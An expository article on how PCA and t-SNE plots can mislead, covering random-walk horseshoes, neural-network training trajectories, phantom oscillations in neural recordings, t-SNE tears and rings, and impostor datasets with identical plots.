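Training a neural network also produces a path. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and each of many thousands of training steps moves that point slightly.

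### A walk along the edges of a cube

Start at the corner (0, 0, 0) of a cube and walk along three edges, to (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1). Each move is at right angles to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two of these corners equals the number of moves between them: 1, 2 or 3. PCA of the four points gives eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.5 and 0.29, and the first two components place the corners at

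(0.85, 0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.85, 0.35).

This is again a U, for the same reason as in the voting model, where each step from left to right changed votes that no earlier step had changed.

A random walk in a high-dimensional space does almost the same thing, because two random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle. If the average squared length of a step is 1, the expected squared distance between positions i and j is |i − j| in any number of dimensions, but the actual squared distance stays close to that value only in many dimensions. For Gaussian steps spread evenly over d dimensions, it typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/d), which is 1.4 percent for 10,000 dimensions and 141 percent for one.

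### From squared distances to cosines

For a long walk, let x run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and choose units in which the squared distance between positions x and y is |x − y|. The calculation then follows the same route as for the exponential kernel of the House model, but it is easier. Double-centring and multiplying by −½ gives −½|x − y| plus terms that depend on x alone or y alone. As before, each eigenfunction f averages zero, and these terms contribute only a constant c:

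λf(x) = −½ ∫ |x − y| f(y) dy + c, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Differentiating once gives half the integral of f to the right of x minus half the integral to its left. These two integrals add up to zero, so

λf′(x) = −∫ f(y) dy, with the integral now running from 0 to x.

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so f is flat at both ends. Differentiating again gives λf″ = −f, whose solutions are sines and cosines. The only ones that are flat at both ends and average zero are

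fₖ(x) = cos(kπx), with λₖ = 1/(k²π²), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The eigenvalues sum to 1/6, so component k accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 percent.

The shape of the plot follows from the double-angle identity, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second component is an exact quadratic function of the first, so the horseshoe is a parabola here, unlike in the House model. The third component is a cubic function of the first and gives an S-shaped curve. Plotting the third against the second gives a path that crosses itself and encloses a loop. Plotting the fourth against the second gives another parabola, which the walk traces once and then retraces backwards. All of these are Lissajous curves, which appear when two coordinates are waves of different frequencies.

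The walk's distance from its start keeps growing, and nothing in the walk changes or reverses at the halfway point. In the plot, however, the first component changes steadily from start to finish, while the second changes until halfway and then returns to its initial value. An analyst could easily misread the first as progress and the second as a temporary strategy that the process later abandons.

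The variance shares mislead in a similar way. A high-dimensional walk of 1,000 steps sets off in a new direction at every step, so it does not move mostly in a plane, even though two components hold 76 percent of the variance.

### Two training runs

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved these results for the limit of a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, not just a Gaussian, as long as it spreads over many more dimensions than there are steps. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the components differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines.

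Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to correct the impression, drawn from earlier plots, that a network moves consistently in a small number of directions despite the randomness in its training. Several groups had applied PCA to training runs and found smooth paths, with 80 to 90 percent of the variance in the first few components. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), by the blogger hardmath123, recounts that one of those papers, from 2016, contained Lissajous curves that its author found hard to explain. Similarly, in human genetics, a 1994 book reported wave-like patterns in the principal components of genetic data, and in 2008 Novembre and Stephens explained them as a product of the method.

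To compare with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained two models. They trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 29 percent accuracy. They also trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection, where it reached 71 percent. PCA on 25 million dimensions was not feasible, so they first projected the parameters onto 30,000 random directions. They then ran PCA separately on stretches from the beginning, middle and end of training, and on snapshots from the whole run.

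In the middle of training, the plots of ResNet-50 looked almost identical to those of a random walk, with the same parabola and loops. The variance shares also matched, except that the first component's share was larger than in a random walk, especially near the end of training. The ends of the parabola also turned slightly outwards. Both differences suggest that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods, as a random walk with constant drift does. The first component of such a walk picks up the drift, and the remaining components still behave like those of a walk without drift.

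The linear classifier matched a random walk less well. Its early path resembled one, although more of the variance was in the first few components. By the middle of training, the later components' shares of the variance had levelled off, as they do for a walk that a constant pull keeps near one place. In the final version of the paper, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein add a small network trained on handwritten digits and conclude that all three models resemble a random walk with drift.

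The pull towards a fixed point limits where the theorem applies. If each step also removes a fraction α of the distance to that point, the walk behaves like a free one for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 steps when α = 0.01, and then wanders over a sphere around the point. A walk that runs many times longer than that does not produce a parabola. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were intact at α = 0.0001, visibly distorted at 0.001 and unrecognisable at 0.1.

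The comparison shows that a plot of the leading components looks much the same for a random walk as for a training run, so the smoothness and the large variance shares can't support the claim that training is simple. The researchers judged most of the resemblance by eye, but the claim they were testing also rested on how the plots looked. Training itself is not random, because a network that wandered at random through 25 million dimensions would not learn to name the object in 71 percent of photographs.

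The same problem affects plots that follow a single input through a network. In many designs each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation takes one step per layer. Unrelated updates would make the second principal component peak in the middle layers and then return to its initial level, so such a peak is not evidence that those layers do something special. These curves can mislead even people who know the mathematics. Two researchers randomly sampling the parameters of a small network saw similar curves and concluded that the sampler was still drifting in some hidden direction, although it had settled by all their other measurements. One of them later ran PCA on a plain random walk and saw the same kind of curve.

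### Phantom oscillations in the brain

Neuroscientists often use PCA to summarise recordings of many cells or brain areas over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that the components can oscillate even when nothing in the recorded signals does. These oscillations can come from smoothness, meaning that each measurement resembles those just before and after it, or from the same signal arriving slightly earlier in some recordings than in others.

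Smoothness has much the same effect as it does in a random walk. If the similarity of two moments depends only on the time between them, the principal components are approximately waves, and the slow waves come first because most of the variation in a smooth signal is slow. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that researchers had long ago found such waves in the principal components of natural images, where neighbouring points also tend to be alike. Many different signals have similar slow parts, so very different data can produce nearly the same components.

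The effect of shifts takes only a line of algebra, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* sets out. Suppose that every cell responds with the same bell-shaped rise and fall z(t), but that cell i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

Without shifts, one component describes all the cells, but with shifts, a second appears, shaped like the slope z′, which rises above zero and then falls below it. The next term of the expansion adds a third component with one more swing. The paper found components like these in recordings from a memory experiment. The researchers had pooled cells from different sessions, where response timing inevitably varied. The paper concludes that the second and third components were probably artefacts of that pooling.

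Konstantin (2012) produced the same effect with a few lines of code. He chose 50 numbers at random, repeated each five times to make a list of 250, and then made 1,000 copies of the list, each rotated by a random amount. The principal components of the copies were sines and cosines, although the original list contained no regular wave.

A common safeguard in statistics is to split the data in two and check that the pattern from one half reappears in the other. Here that check is falsely reassuring, because both halves are equally smooth and therefore both produce the waves. An unrelated recording of the same length would also produce them.

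### When a turning point is real

Defenders of these plots reasonably reply that a turn can still mark a stage of learning. Suppose a network passes through three states, A, B and C, and the change from A to B is at right angles to the change from B to C. Three points always fit in a plane, so the plot shows their triangle exactly, with B at the turn. This remains true if the network spends 10 percent of its training in A, 20 percent in B and 70 percent in C. The first component then measures development instead of elapsed time, and the turn marks the middle stage.

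The argument is correct, but it does not follow that a turn at some time other than halfway marks a stage. A steady random walk turns exactly halfway, but one whose steps shrink turns early. For example, if five snapshots are separated by moves at right angles, with squared lengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the second component reaches its extreme at the second snapshot, not the third. Steps often shrink during training, so an early turn may show only that the network moved quickly at first.

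Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, put the reply to a better test. They trained 24 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue a series of number pairs. Each series was generated by a hidden linear rule plus some noise. A network could solve the task by memorising the rules in its training data and working out which one applied. It could also estimate the rule directly from the examples with ridge regression, a standard method that works for new rules too. The number of rules in the training data varied between networks, from one to unlimited.

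The researchers saved each network at 2,203 points during training and recorded its predictions on the same 512 series. They ran a single PCA on the predictions of all 24 networks. Networks that saw very few rules went straight towards memorisation, and those that saw very many went straight to ridge regression. For networks that saw between 16 and 128 rules, the path first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

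The bend would prove little on its own, but the researchers also measured each network's error on rules it had never seen, without using PCA. For these middle networks, the error fell and then rose, and its lowest point coincided with the turn in the second component. This happened at about step 2,600 of 150,000 with 16 rules, and at about step 14,700 with 128 rules. All the networks had the same snapshot schedule and plot axes, so neither can explain why some turned so much later than others. The researchers also used all the recorded predictions, rather than just two components, to check whether the networks approached ridge regression.

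Carroll and colleagues say they consider the turn meaningful only because the error on new rules is consistent with it. They also found that snapshots taken at equal intervals gave noticeably different curves from snapshots concentrated early in training. The reply about stages therefore holds for these networks, but the plot was useful for suggesting where to look, and the separate error measurement established the stage.

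### Null data with the same smoothness

Often no separate measurement exists, and the best available check is to run PCA on null data. Shuffling the time points makes a poor null because it destroys the smoothness. Almost any real recording will look more orderly than its shuffled copies, simply because each moment resembles the next. Psychologists looking for rhythms in attention have made this mistake. Their shuffled data could rule out only a complete lack of structure in time, so the comparison could not distinguish a rhythm from a slow, irregular drift.

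Suitable null data must therefore be as smooth as the real data. *Monte Carlo SSA* (1996), a climate science paper, addresses this problem with a method for detecting irregular oscillations against coloured noise, which is stronger at some frequencies than at others, as a slowly drifting signal is.

For recordings of many cells, one solution is to shift each cell's recording in time by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. Each recording keeps its own smoothness, but the timing between cells is lost. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* describes how activity in a brain area involved in navigation travels around a ring, and it defines the stage of each cycle as an angle in the plane of the first two components. This control can test that kind of claim, because smooth but unrelated recordings can also trace curves in that plane, and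 shifted data would show how often they do.

The same trick fails for a training run, because the parameters end far from where they began, and joining the end to the beginning would create a sudden jump. A better null keeps the length of every recorded move and reverses the direction of a random half of them. If all the moves are at right angles, reversing some of them leaves every distance unchanged, and the plot comes out the same. If the network was heading somewhere, the reversals destroy that progress, and the first component's share of the variance drops. Many training methods carry part of each move over into the next, so an analyst should reverse whole blocks of consecutive moves to preserve this smoothness. Repeating the procedure a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a parabola as sharp, or a turn as early, as the one in the real plot. (For plots of activations,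 researchers sometimes use a network with random weights as the control.)

Some patterns are hard to explain by smoothness, even without a simulation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei and applies PCA to the list of numbers it learned for each proton count. According to the paper, phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance. The paper argues that its own plots are different because they show a periodic pattern and a split between even and odd numbers. The split is the stronger evidence, because smoothness would place 51 close to both 50 and 52, but the split separates it from both. The periodic pattern would need a comparison with smooth null data, which also produce waves.

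## A known line or curve drawn by t-SNE

The 2008 horseshoe theorem applies to multidimensional scaling and related kernel methods. It doesn't cover t-SNE, which does not take its final layout from eigenvectors, so a researcher can't cite it to explain a U in a t-SNE plot. Explaining the U requires knowing what t-SNE does to points in a known order.

Part of the reasoning carries over to t-SNE, because during early exaggeration it approximately computes the same kind of waves that bend an ordering into a horseshoe. Repulsion then dominates and can stretch the curve, fold it or break it into pieces. Researchers have studied both phases using data whose shape they chose, such as a straight line, a flat grid or a circle.

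### How little holds a long line together

With 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line and a perplexity of 5, the Gaussian around each point has a width of about 1.4 spacings. Each adjacent point receives 31 percent of the probability, each point two places away 14 percent, and each point five places away less than 0.1 percent. A point in the middle of the line therefore noticeably attracts about ten others and effectively only repels the remaining 1,989.

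The attraction is nearly the same for a straight line, a coil, a U or a figure of eight, as long as each point stays beside its neighbours. Even a tear adds little to the error that t-SNE minimises. If the plot cuts the line between points 1,000 and 1,001, the pairs it separates account for less than 0.1 percent of the total probability.

Tears also tend to last. The pull between two neighbours is proportional to d/(1 + d²), where d is their distance in the plot. It is strongest at one unit and a twenty-fifth as strong at 50 units. Once two torn ends drift apart, they soon have almost no tendency to rejoin, and every point between them pushes them further apart. The overall shape of a long curve in the plot therefore depends heavily on where the points were before repulsion became strong.

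### Early exaggeration as repeated averaging

At the start of a typical run, all points sit within a tiny region. Distances in the plot are close to zero, so the pull between two neighbours is simply proportional to their distance. If exaggeration makes the attraction strong enough for us to ignore the repulsion, each step does the following to every point:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + η Σⱼ vᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ).

Here vᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between points i and j in the data, and η is the step size. Each point moves part of the way towards the weighted average of its neighbours. The horizontal and vertical coordinates change independently, so we can follow one at a time. If the vector y lists one coordinate of every point, the step is y ← (I − ηL)y. The matrix L, the graph Laplacian, has each point's total link strength on its diagonal and −vᵢⱼ everywhere else.

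For a chain in which each point has a link of strength 1 to the point before it and the point after it, the eigenvectors of L are waves:

fₖ(i) = cos(kπ(i − ½)/n), with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(kπ/n), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1.

The case k = 0 gives every point the same coordinate, so it only sets the position of the whole plot. The next two waves have these values for five points:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
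|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(π(i − ½)/5), eigenvalue 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| cos(2π(i − ½)/5), eigenvalue 1.38 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

Plotting the second row against the first gives a U. The two rows are the same cosines that PCA extracts from a long random walk, so the U is again an exact parabola. The calculation used only the links between adjacent points, so it would give the same U for a straight wire, a bent wire or a spiral.

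Averaging brings out the slow waves because each step multiplies a wave by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the wave's eigenvalue, and slow waves have the smallest eigenvalues. With five points and η = ¼, ten steps leave 37 percent of the slowest wave, 1.4 percent of the next and practically nothing of the rest. Spectral methods use the eigenvectors of such a matrix directly. One of them, Laplacian eigenmaps, plots the two slowest waves against each other, so a chain always comes out as a U.

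Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, pointed out that early exaggeration becomes a spectral method if the exaggeration factor grows without limit while the step size shrinks to match. Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, proved that the two become equivalent as the number of points grows. Their proof requires that the points start close to the origin, that the exaggeration factor is large enough and that the number of steps is limited. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024) explains that, for strongly clustered data, one can replace the whole early exaggeration phase with spectral coordinates and continue from there.

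### A U, a straight line or a tangle

Laplacian eigenmaps guarantees a U because its two coordinates must be different waves, a constraint that early exaggeration lacks. From a random start, each coordinate is its own mixture of all the waves. Once averaging leaves only the two slowest waves, f₁ and f₂, the horizontal coordinate is af₁ + bf₂ and the vertical coordinate is cf₁ + df₂ for some constants a, b, c and d, which gives a slanted U. With more averaging, f₂ fades as well, both coordinates become multiples of f₁, and the points fall on a straight line.

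When Böhm and colleagues used very strong exaggeration for many steps, the plot collapsed to one dimension. With moderate exaggeration, the remaining repulsion prevented the collapse and brought out the second wave.

Linderman and Steinerberger's experiments also fit this account. They ran t-SNE on a straight line in three dimensions from a random start. With the default settings of a common program, the line came out tangled. They report that parts of it interlocked after the initial contraction and could not separate. When they raised the exaggeration factor to 20 times the number of points, with a step size of 0.05, early exaggeration recovered the line.

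They also obtained a line from the Swiss roll, a standard test shape that looks like a rolled-up sheet of paper. The order along the line was correct, but the line did not show the sheet's width, so a reader who took the picture literally would have mistaken a surface for a curve.

A rough calculation explains why default settings give a tangle. Suppose that each step moves every point all the way to the weighted average of its neighbours. On the line of 2,000 points with a perplexity of 5, the usual 250 steps of early exaggeration reduce the 35th-slowest wave only to about a third of its initial size, and they reduce slower waves less. A random start therefore leaves this phase as a mixture of dozens of waves. The slowest wave would outweigh the next by ten to one only after about 230,000 steps. At a perplexity of 30, each average covers a longer stretch of the line, and only about seven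 waves keep more than a third of their size. This is one reason why a higher perplexity helps with long curves. (Real programs add momentum, which speeds up the averaging, while repulsion interferes with it, so these figures are only a guide.)

It is therefore uncertain how well the theory describes ordinary plots. Linderman and Steinerberger suggest an exaggeration factor of a tenth of the number of points, which is 200 for 2,000 points, while the default is 12. They left open whether the default behaves in essentially the same way. Li and Mossel note that other theoretical work on early exaggeration also assumes a factor that grows with the number of points. In their experiments, which used points from spheres, the layout just after early exaggeration differed greatly from the final one.

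More averaging does not always help. A chain is a single connected piece, so every wave eventually fades except the constant one, which puts every point in the same place. For data without strong clusters, Cai and Ma suggest stopping early exaggeration after about (log n)² steps, which is 57 for 2,000 points. They found that stopping too late can create false clusters.

### A horseshoe in the starting position

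Many researchers avoid the tangle by starting from something better than random positions. In the versions Böhm and colleagues used, openTSNE started by default from the PCA plot, scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.0001, UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps, and ForceAtlas2 started from random positions. Defaults change between versions, so a reader needs to know which program and version produced a plot.

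Starting t-SNE from a PCA plot can introduce a horseshoe. If the data come from a long random walk in many dimensions, the first two principal components are very nearly the two slowest waves of the chain, which form a parabola when plotted against each other. The averaging during early exaggeration shrinks these waves but barely changes their form, so the parabola remains, and repulsion then enlarges it. A t-SNE plot of a training run could show a U for this reason alone, so its agreement with the PCA plot would not count as a second piece of evidence.

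Spectral initialization arranges the points in a U even when the data lie on a straight line, whereas PCA initialization would keep them straight. If an ordered data set looks straight in a PCA plot but arched in a UMAP plot, the arch may therefore come from the initialization.

The scale of the starting layout also matters. When Böhm and colleagues started t-SNE from a PCA plot of handwritten digits with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 0.0001, the attractive forces were too weak to gather the groups during early exaggeration. An analyst who doesn't scale down an informed starting layout can lose much of its benefit.

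### A line, a grid and a circle

Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, repeated the line experiment with a current program. They used 2,000 points on a straight line in three dimensions, a perplexity of 5, and either a random or a PCA start. Both plots twisted the line and broke it into many pieces, with the breaks at different places in each plot. The PCA start kept more of the line together.

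However, the PCA start gave a slightly worse value of the objective that t-SNE minimizes. Haridas and Murray report −5.476 for the PCA start and −5.482 for the random start, leaving out the part of the objective that depends only on the data. Running t-SNE many times and keeping the plot with the lowest value would have selected the less faithful plot.

They also give a value of −1.123 for the line simply projected onto the plane, which seems to suggest that t-SNE's objective prefers broken lines to whole ones. The comparison is unfair because they did not rescale the projected line. In that layout the points lie so close together that the attraction term is almost zero, and the repulsion term is far higher than it needs to be. If one instead places 2,000 evenly spaced points in a straight line one unit apart and uses the same formulas, the value is about −5.7, lower than for either of the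 broken plots. (Irregular spacing would reduce the advantage.)

Gradient descent can therefore fail to find the correct layout even when that layout has a better objective value than the one it reaches. To find it, t-SNE would have to stretch a tiny starting layout to a length of 2,000 units without folding or breaking it.

t-SNE can split data that are already two-dimensional. Haridas and Murray used an example from *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an online guide that uses simple cases to teach readers to avoid misreadings. The data were 400 points in a square grid, so t-SNE had no dimensions to remove and could have returned the grid unchanged. With a perplexity of 4 and nine random starts, t-SNE twisted the grid into two well-separated pieces in two of the nine plots, and all nine contained smaller splits.

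Haridas and Murray used symmetry to explain such twists. Suppose the starting layout leaves the upper half of the grid unchanged and flips the lower half from left to right. Turning the plot by 180 degrees then has the same effect as reflecting the original grid. The forces on the points share this symmetry, so an exact gradient descent step preserves it. When they ran exact gradient descent from this start, with a perplexity of 5, the grid stayed twisted, and the layout departed from symmetry only by rounding errors.

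The same method turns a circle into something like a star. A circle of 1,000 points was divided into five equal arcs, and each arc was initially placed three fifths of a turn from the previous one instead of one fifth. With a perplexity of 10, exact descent kept this arrangement. Starting with 1,800 points and nine arcs gave a different symmetrical figure. A single circle can therefore produce several regular patterns, any of which might look too orderly to be accidental.

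Nobody would choose these starts in practice. The experiments prove that descent can preserve the wrong patterns, but they don't measure how often a random start leads to one. From the five-arc start, openTSNE, whose approximations do not preserve the symmetry exactly, reached a value of −4.31, compared with −3.93 for exact descent. It still kept much of the visible symmetry in many runs. Haridas and Murray do not determine whether the symmetrical layouts are stable or whether a small disturbance would eventually destroy them. Their more general result, that radially symmetric data have infinitely many distinct layouts of this kind, depends on two unproved conjectures.

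The tears in the line and the grid are harder to dismiss because they appeared with ordinary random starts. The perplexities of 4 and 5 are unusually low, so the experiments are a weaker guide to plots made with default settings. But the Swiss roll also broke into separate pieces at a perplexity of 13, with 2,000 points. In a wider 2018 comparison cited by Bergam and colleagues, Im, Verma and Branson concluded that t-SNE is good at revealing clusters but usually fails to reveal manifolds.

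### One data set, three pictures

An analyst can keep the attraction stronger than normal after early exaggeration has ended. Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of this on a chain of 20 round clouds in 50 dimensions. Each cloud contained 1,000 points, and neighbouring centres were six standard deviations apart along a single axis.

The data contain both groups and an order: few points lie between the clouds, and each cloud is much closer to the next than to those further along. Two points from the same cloud are typically about 10 units apart, and two points from adjacent clouds about 11.7. All the plots started from the same random layout, and the t-SNE runs had no early exaggeration phase, so the only difference was the balance of attraction and repulsion that applied throughout each run.

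- With the attraction multiplied by 30, the plot recovered the line almost as well as Laplacian eigenmaps did, but the separate clouds were nearly invisible.
- With the attraction doubled, the clouds became visible, and the line survived only in fragments.
- With the normal balance, the plot clearly showed 20 clusters, and their order was gone entirely.

Each plot shows only part of the structure, so a researcher might report a continuous process from the plot with strong attraction alone, or 20 unrelated types from the standard plot alone. The same trade-off appeared in cells from lab-grown human brain tissue, sampled over four months. Giving each cell many more neighbours also made the path of development clearer in the methods with strong attraction.

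Strong attraction preserves less local detail. For images of handwritten digits, the standard plot kept 34 percent of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. Multiplying the attraction by 4 reduced this to 12 percent, and multiplying it by 30 reduced it to 6 percent. The smooth curve in a plot with strong attraction may therefore show the overall order reasonably well but be a poor guide to which points are close in the original data.

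Böhm and colleagues recommend stronger attraction for continuous data, and the chain of clouds supports this. But stronger attraction also moves t-SNE closer to a spectral method, which turns an ordered chain into a U. The recommendation is sound for recovering the order, but interpreting the curve is risky because the stronger attraction may have added the bend.

### A ring from data without a circle

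The distortions described so far came from data with a real order or surface. Zhang and Steinerberger (2021), in *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, produced a curve from data with neither. Instead of distances, they gave t-SNE a random network of 40,000 points in which every point had the same number of neighbours, k. No point in such a network has a special role, and the network has no centre, ends or loop. They describe it as a model of a single, perfectly uniform cluster.

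t-SNE drew a ring. It appeared with 40, 400 and 4,000 neighbours per point, and Zhang and Steinerberger state that it reflects no circular structure in the data.

They explain the ring by noting that, in a large random network of this kind, the number of links between two groups of points depends almost entirely on the sizes of the groups. t-SNE's objective for any layout therefore depends on how the points spread over the plane and hardly at all on which point goes where. The best distribution of points under this objective is a thin ring, not a disc or a single spot.

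The calculation also predicts that the ring's diameter is proportional to (kn)^(−1/4), where n is the number of points, so 100 times as many neighbours should make the ring about 3.2 times smaller. If a program enlarges every plot to fill the page, this shrinkage is visible only in the numbers on the axes.

Real activations are much less uniform than this network. When Zhang and Steinerberger let the number of neighbours vary at random from point to point, they could not produce equally clear rings. Artificial rings of this kind are probably rare in practice, but they show that t-SNE can draw a closed curve even when the data does not contain one.

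### Which features survive a change of settings

A practical check is to remake the plot with different random seeds, at least one informed start, several perplexities and several strengths of attraction. Cai and Ma also advise several runs, because a random start followed by repulsion between groups occasionally creates false clusters. They consider a random start reliable for showing which cluster a point belongs to, but not for showing where the clusters lie relative to one another.

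This check works well against accidents of a single run. In Haridas and Murray's torn line, for example, the breaks moved when the starting position changed, so an analyst who had named the pieces in one plot would have found different pieces in the next. However, the check works only if the seeds change the starting position. If all ten runs start from the same PCA plot, they will produce nearly identical pictures, and the last nine will add little to the first.

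A shape that persists across runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bias in the method can affect every run. The line broke with both starts, and only the location of the breaks changed, so the false claim that the data form separate pieces would have passed the test. The U of a chain returns whenever the method starts from the chain's slowest waves, and the ring of the random network returned at all three numbers of neighbours.

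A real feature can also fail the test. The chain of clouds had an order in the data, which was clear in the plot made with strong attraction but absent from the standard plot. When a feature appears under some settings but not others, the analyst should check the data before discarding it.

To check a suspected gap, the analyst can measure the original distances between the points on either side of it. On the torn line, these points would be as close together as other adjacent points. To check a suspected curve, the analyst can add up the original distances between consecutive points and compare the total with the original distance between the two ends. On a straight line the two numbers are equal, even if the plot shows a perfect U. A large difference means that the path bends in the original space. The analyst can then run t-SNE on null data with the same smoothness, using the same start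 and settings, to test whether the bend is more than a random walk would produce.

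## Different data, the same t-SNE plot

Measuring the original distances would reveal the tears in the line of 2,000 points. The plot can't replace that measurement, because Bergam and colleagues proved that strongly and barely separated clusters can have exactly the same t-SNE plot. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are distinct enough in the data. Both results follow from the way t-SNE turns distances into probabilities, even though they seem to contradict each other.

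### A constant that cancels

Suppose a point has three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, and that 2σ² = 1. The Gaussian gives them weights of e^(−1) = 0.368, e^(−2) = 0.135 and e^(−4) = 0.018. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.522, gives the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Now add 100 to every squared distance, which makes them 101, 102 and 104. Each weight becomes smaller by a factor of e^100, but so does the sum, and the probabilities are still 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. For any constant C,

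exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C)/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

because every term on the left, above and below the line, contains the same factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²). Yet the two sets of neighbours are very different. In the first, the farthest neighbour is twice as far away as the nearest. In the second, it is only 1.015 times as far away.

The probabilities agree at every width, so for a given perplexity the search for σᵢ finds the same width in both cases. t-SNE doesn't use the original distances after this step, so from the same starting positions it makes the same moves and produces the same plot. Multiplying every distance by a constant also leaves the plot unchanged, because σᵢ scales by the same factor.

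Points with the enlarged distances are easy to construct. Each original point gets a new dimension of its own and is moved a distance of √(C/2) along it. Any two points then differ in two new coordinates, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance. This works for any dataset and any positive C, though it requires many extra dimensions.

### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues mainly use the silhouette score to measure how strongly data is clustered. For each point, a is its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none.

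If the squared distance is 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of two different groups, the score is 1 − 1/√3, or 0.42. Adding 100 to all the squared distances reduces the score to 0.01 and leaves the t-SNE plots unchanged.

The theorem extends this to any dataset with a grouping. For any ε above 0 and up to 1, there is an impostor dataset that has the same stationary plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score ε times the original. A stationary plot is one where the gradient is zero, which includes every layout where gradient descent could settle, including the best one. In the most extreme case, the plot has a perfect score of 1, while the data behind it can have any score between 0 and 1.

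The impostor still has some cluster structure. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. In the example above, each point is still closer to every member of its own group than to any point outside it. The theorem therefore shows that a plot can't reveal how strong the clusters are, but not that t-SNE invents clusters in data that have none.

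The researchers used PBMC3k, a standard dataset of gene activity in blood cells, with 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. They rescaled the squared distances between cells so that the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to each, and used classical MDS to turn the results into coordinates for an impostor dataset. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor were practically indistinguishable. A heat map of the input distances showed clear blocks for the real cells and much fainter ones for the impostor. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both, but in different places.

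### The same shift in classical MDS

Classical MDS responds to the constant in a way that a reader can detect. The shift leaves the zeros on the diagonal of D₂, the table of squared distances, alone, so the new table is D₂ + C(11ᵀ − I). Double-centring removes the constant table 11ᵀ and leaves

S′ = S + (C/2)H.

Every eigenvector u of S with a non-zero eigenvalue λ averages zero, so Hu = u and

S′u = (λ + C/2)u.

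The eigenvectors stay the same. Every eigenvalue rises by C/2, including those that were zero, except the constant vector's, which stays at zero. For three points in a row, one unit apart, the eigenvalues were 2 and 0. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 52 and 50, and the first component's share of the variance drops from 100 percent to 51 percent.

The PCA plot of an impostor can look nearly as well clustered as the original's, since only the relative lengths of the axes change. The impostor can be identified by the share of variance in its first two components. In a dataset of 50 dimensions, that share must be at least 4 percent. For an impostor with 2,638 points, it approaches 2/2,637, or less than 0.1 percent, as the constant grows.

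Running PCA before t-SNE discards most of the extra dimensions, so the constant no longer cancels exactly. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. They could still produce datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

### Almost equidistant points

An impostor with a large enough constant is close to a regular simplex, a set of points that are all the same distance apart. So every stationary t-SNE plot of n points is also a stationary plot of some dataset whose squared distances are all within, say, 1 percent of one another. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances in a simplex of 200 points by at most 1 percent, and different changes produced very different plots. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

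These changes were designed to produce particular pictures, and random changes of the same size would not be expected to form clusters. But high-dimensional data are often close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. For points from a Gaussian cloud in 2,000 dimensions, squared distances typically vary by only about 3 percent, so t-SNE has to base its picture on small differences.

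A single added point can also change the plot. The researchers drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared, though the PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point.

This happens because, in high dimensions, the inserted point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two points from the same cloud have a squared distance of about 4,000, but the squared distance from either to the centre is only about 2,000. With one neighbour so much closer than the rest, t-SNE can reach a perplexity of 30 only by widening each Gaussian until it gives the other 399 points nearly equal weight. By a rough calculation, about half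 of each point's probability then goes to the inserted point, and much of the rest is spread across both clouds.

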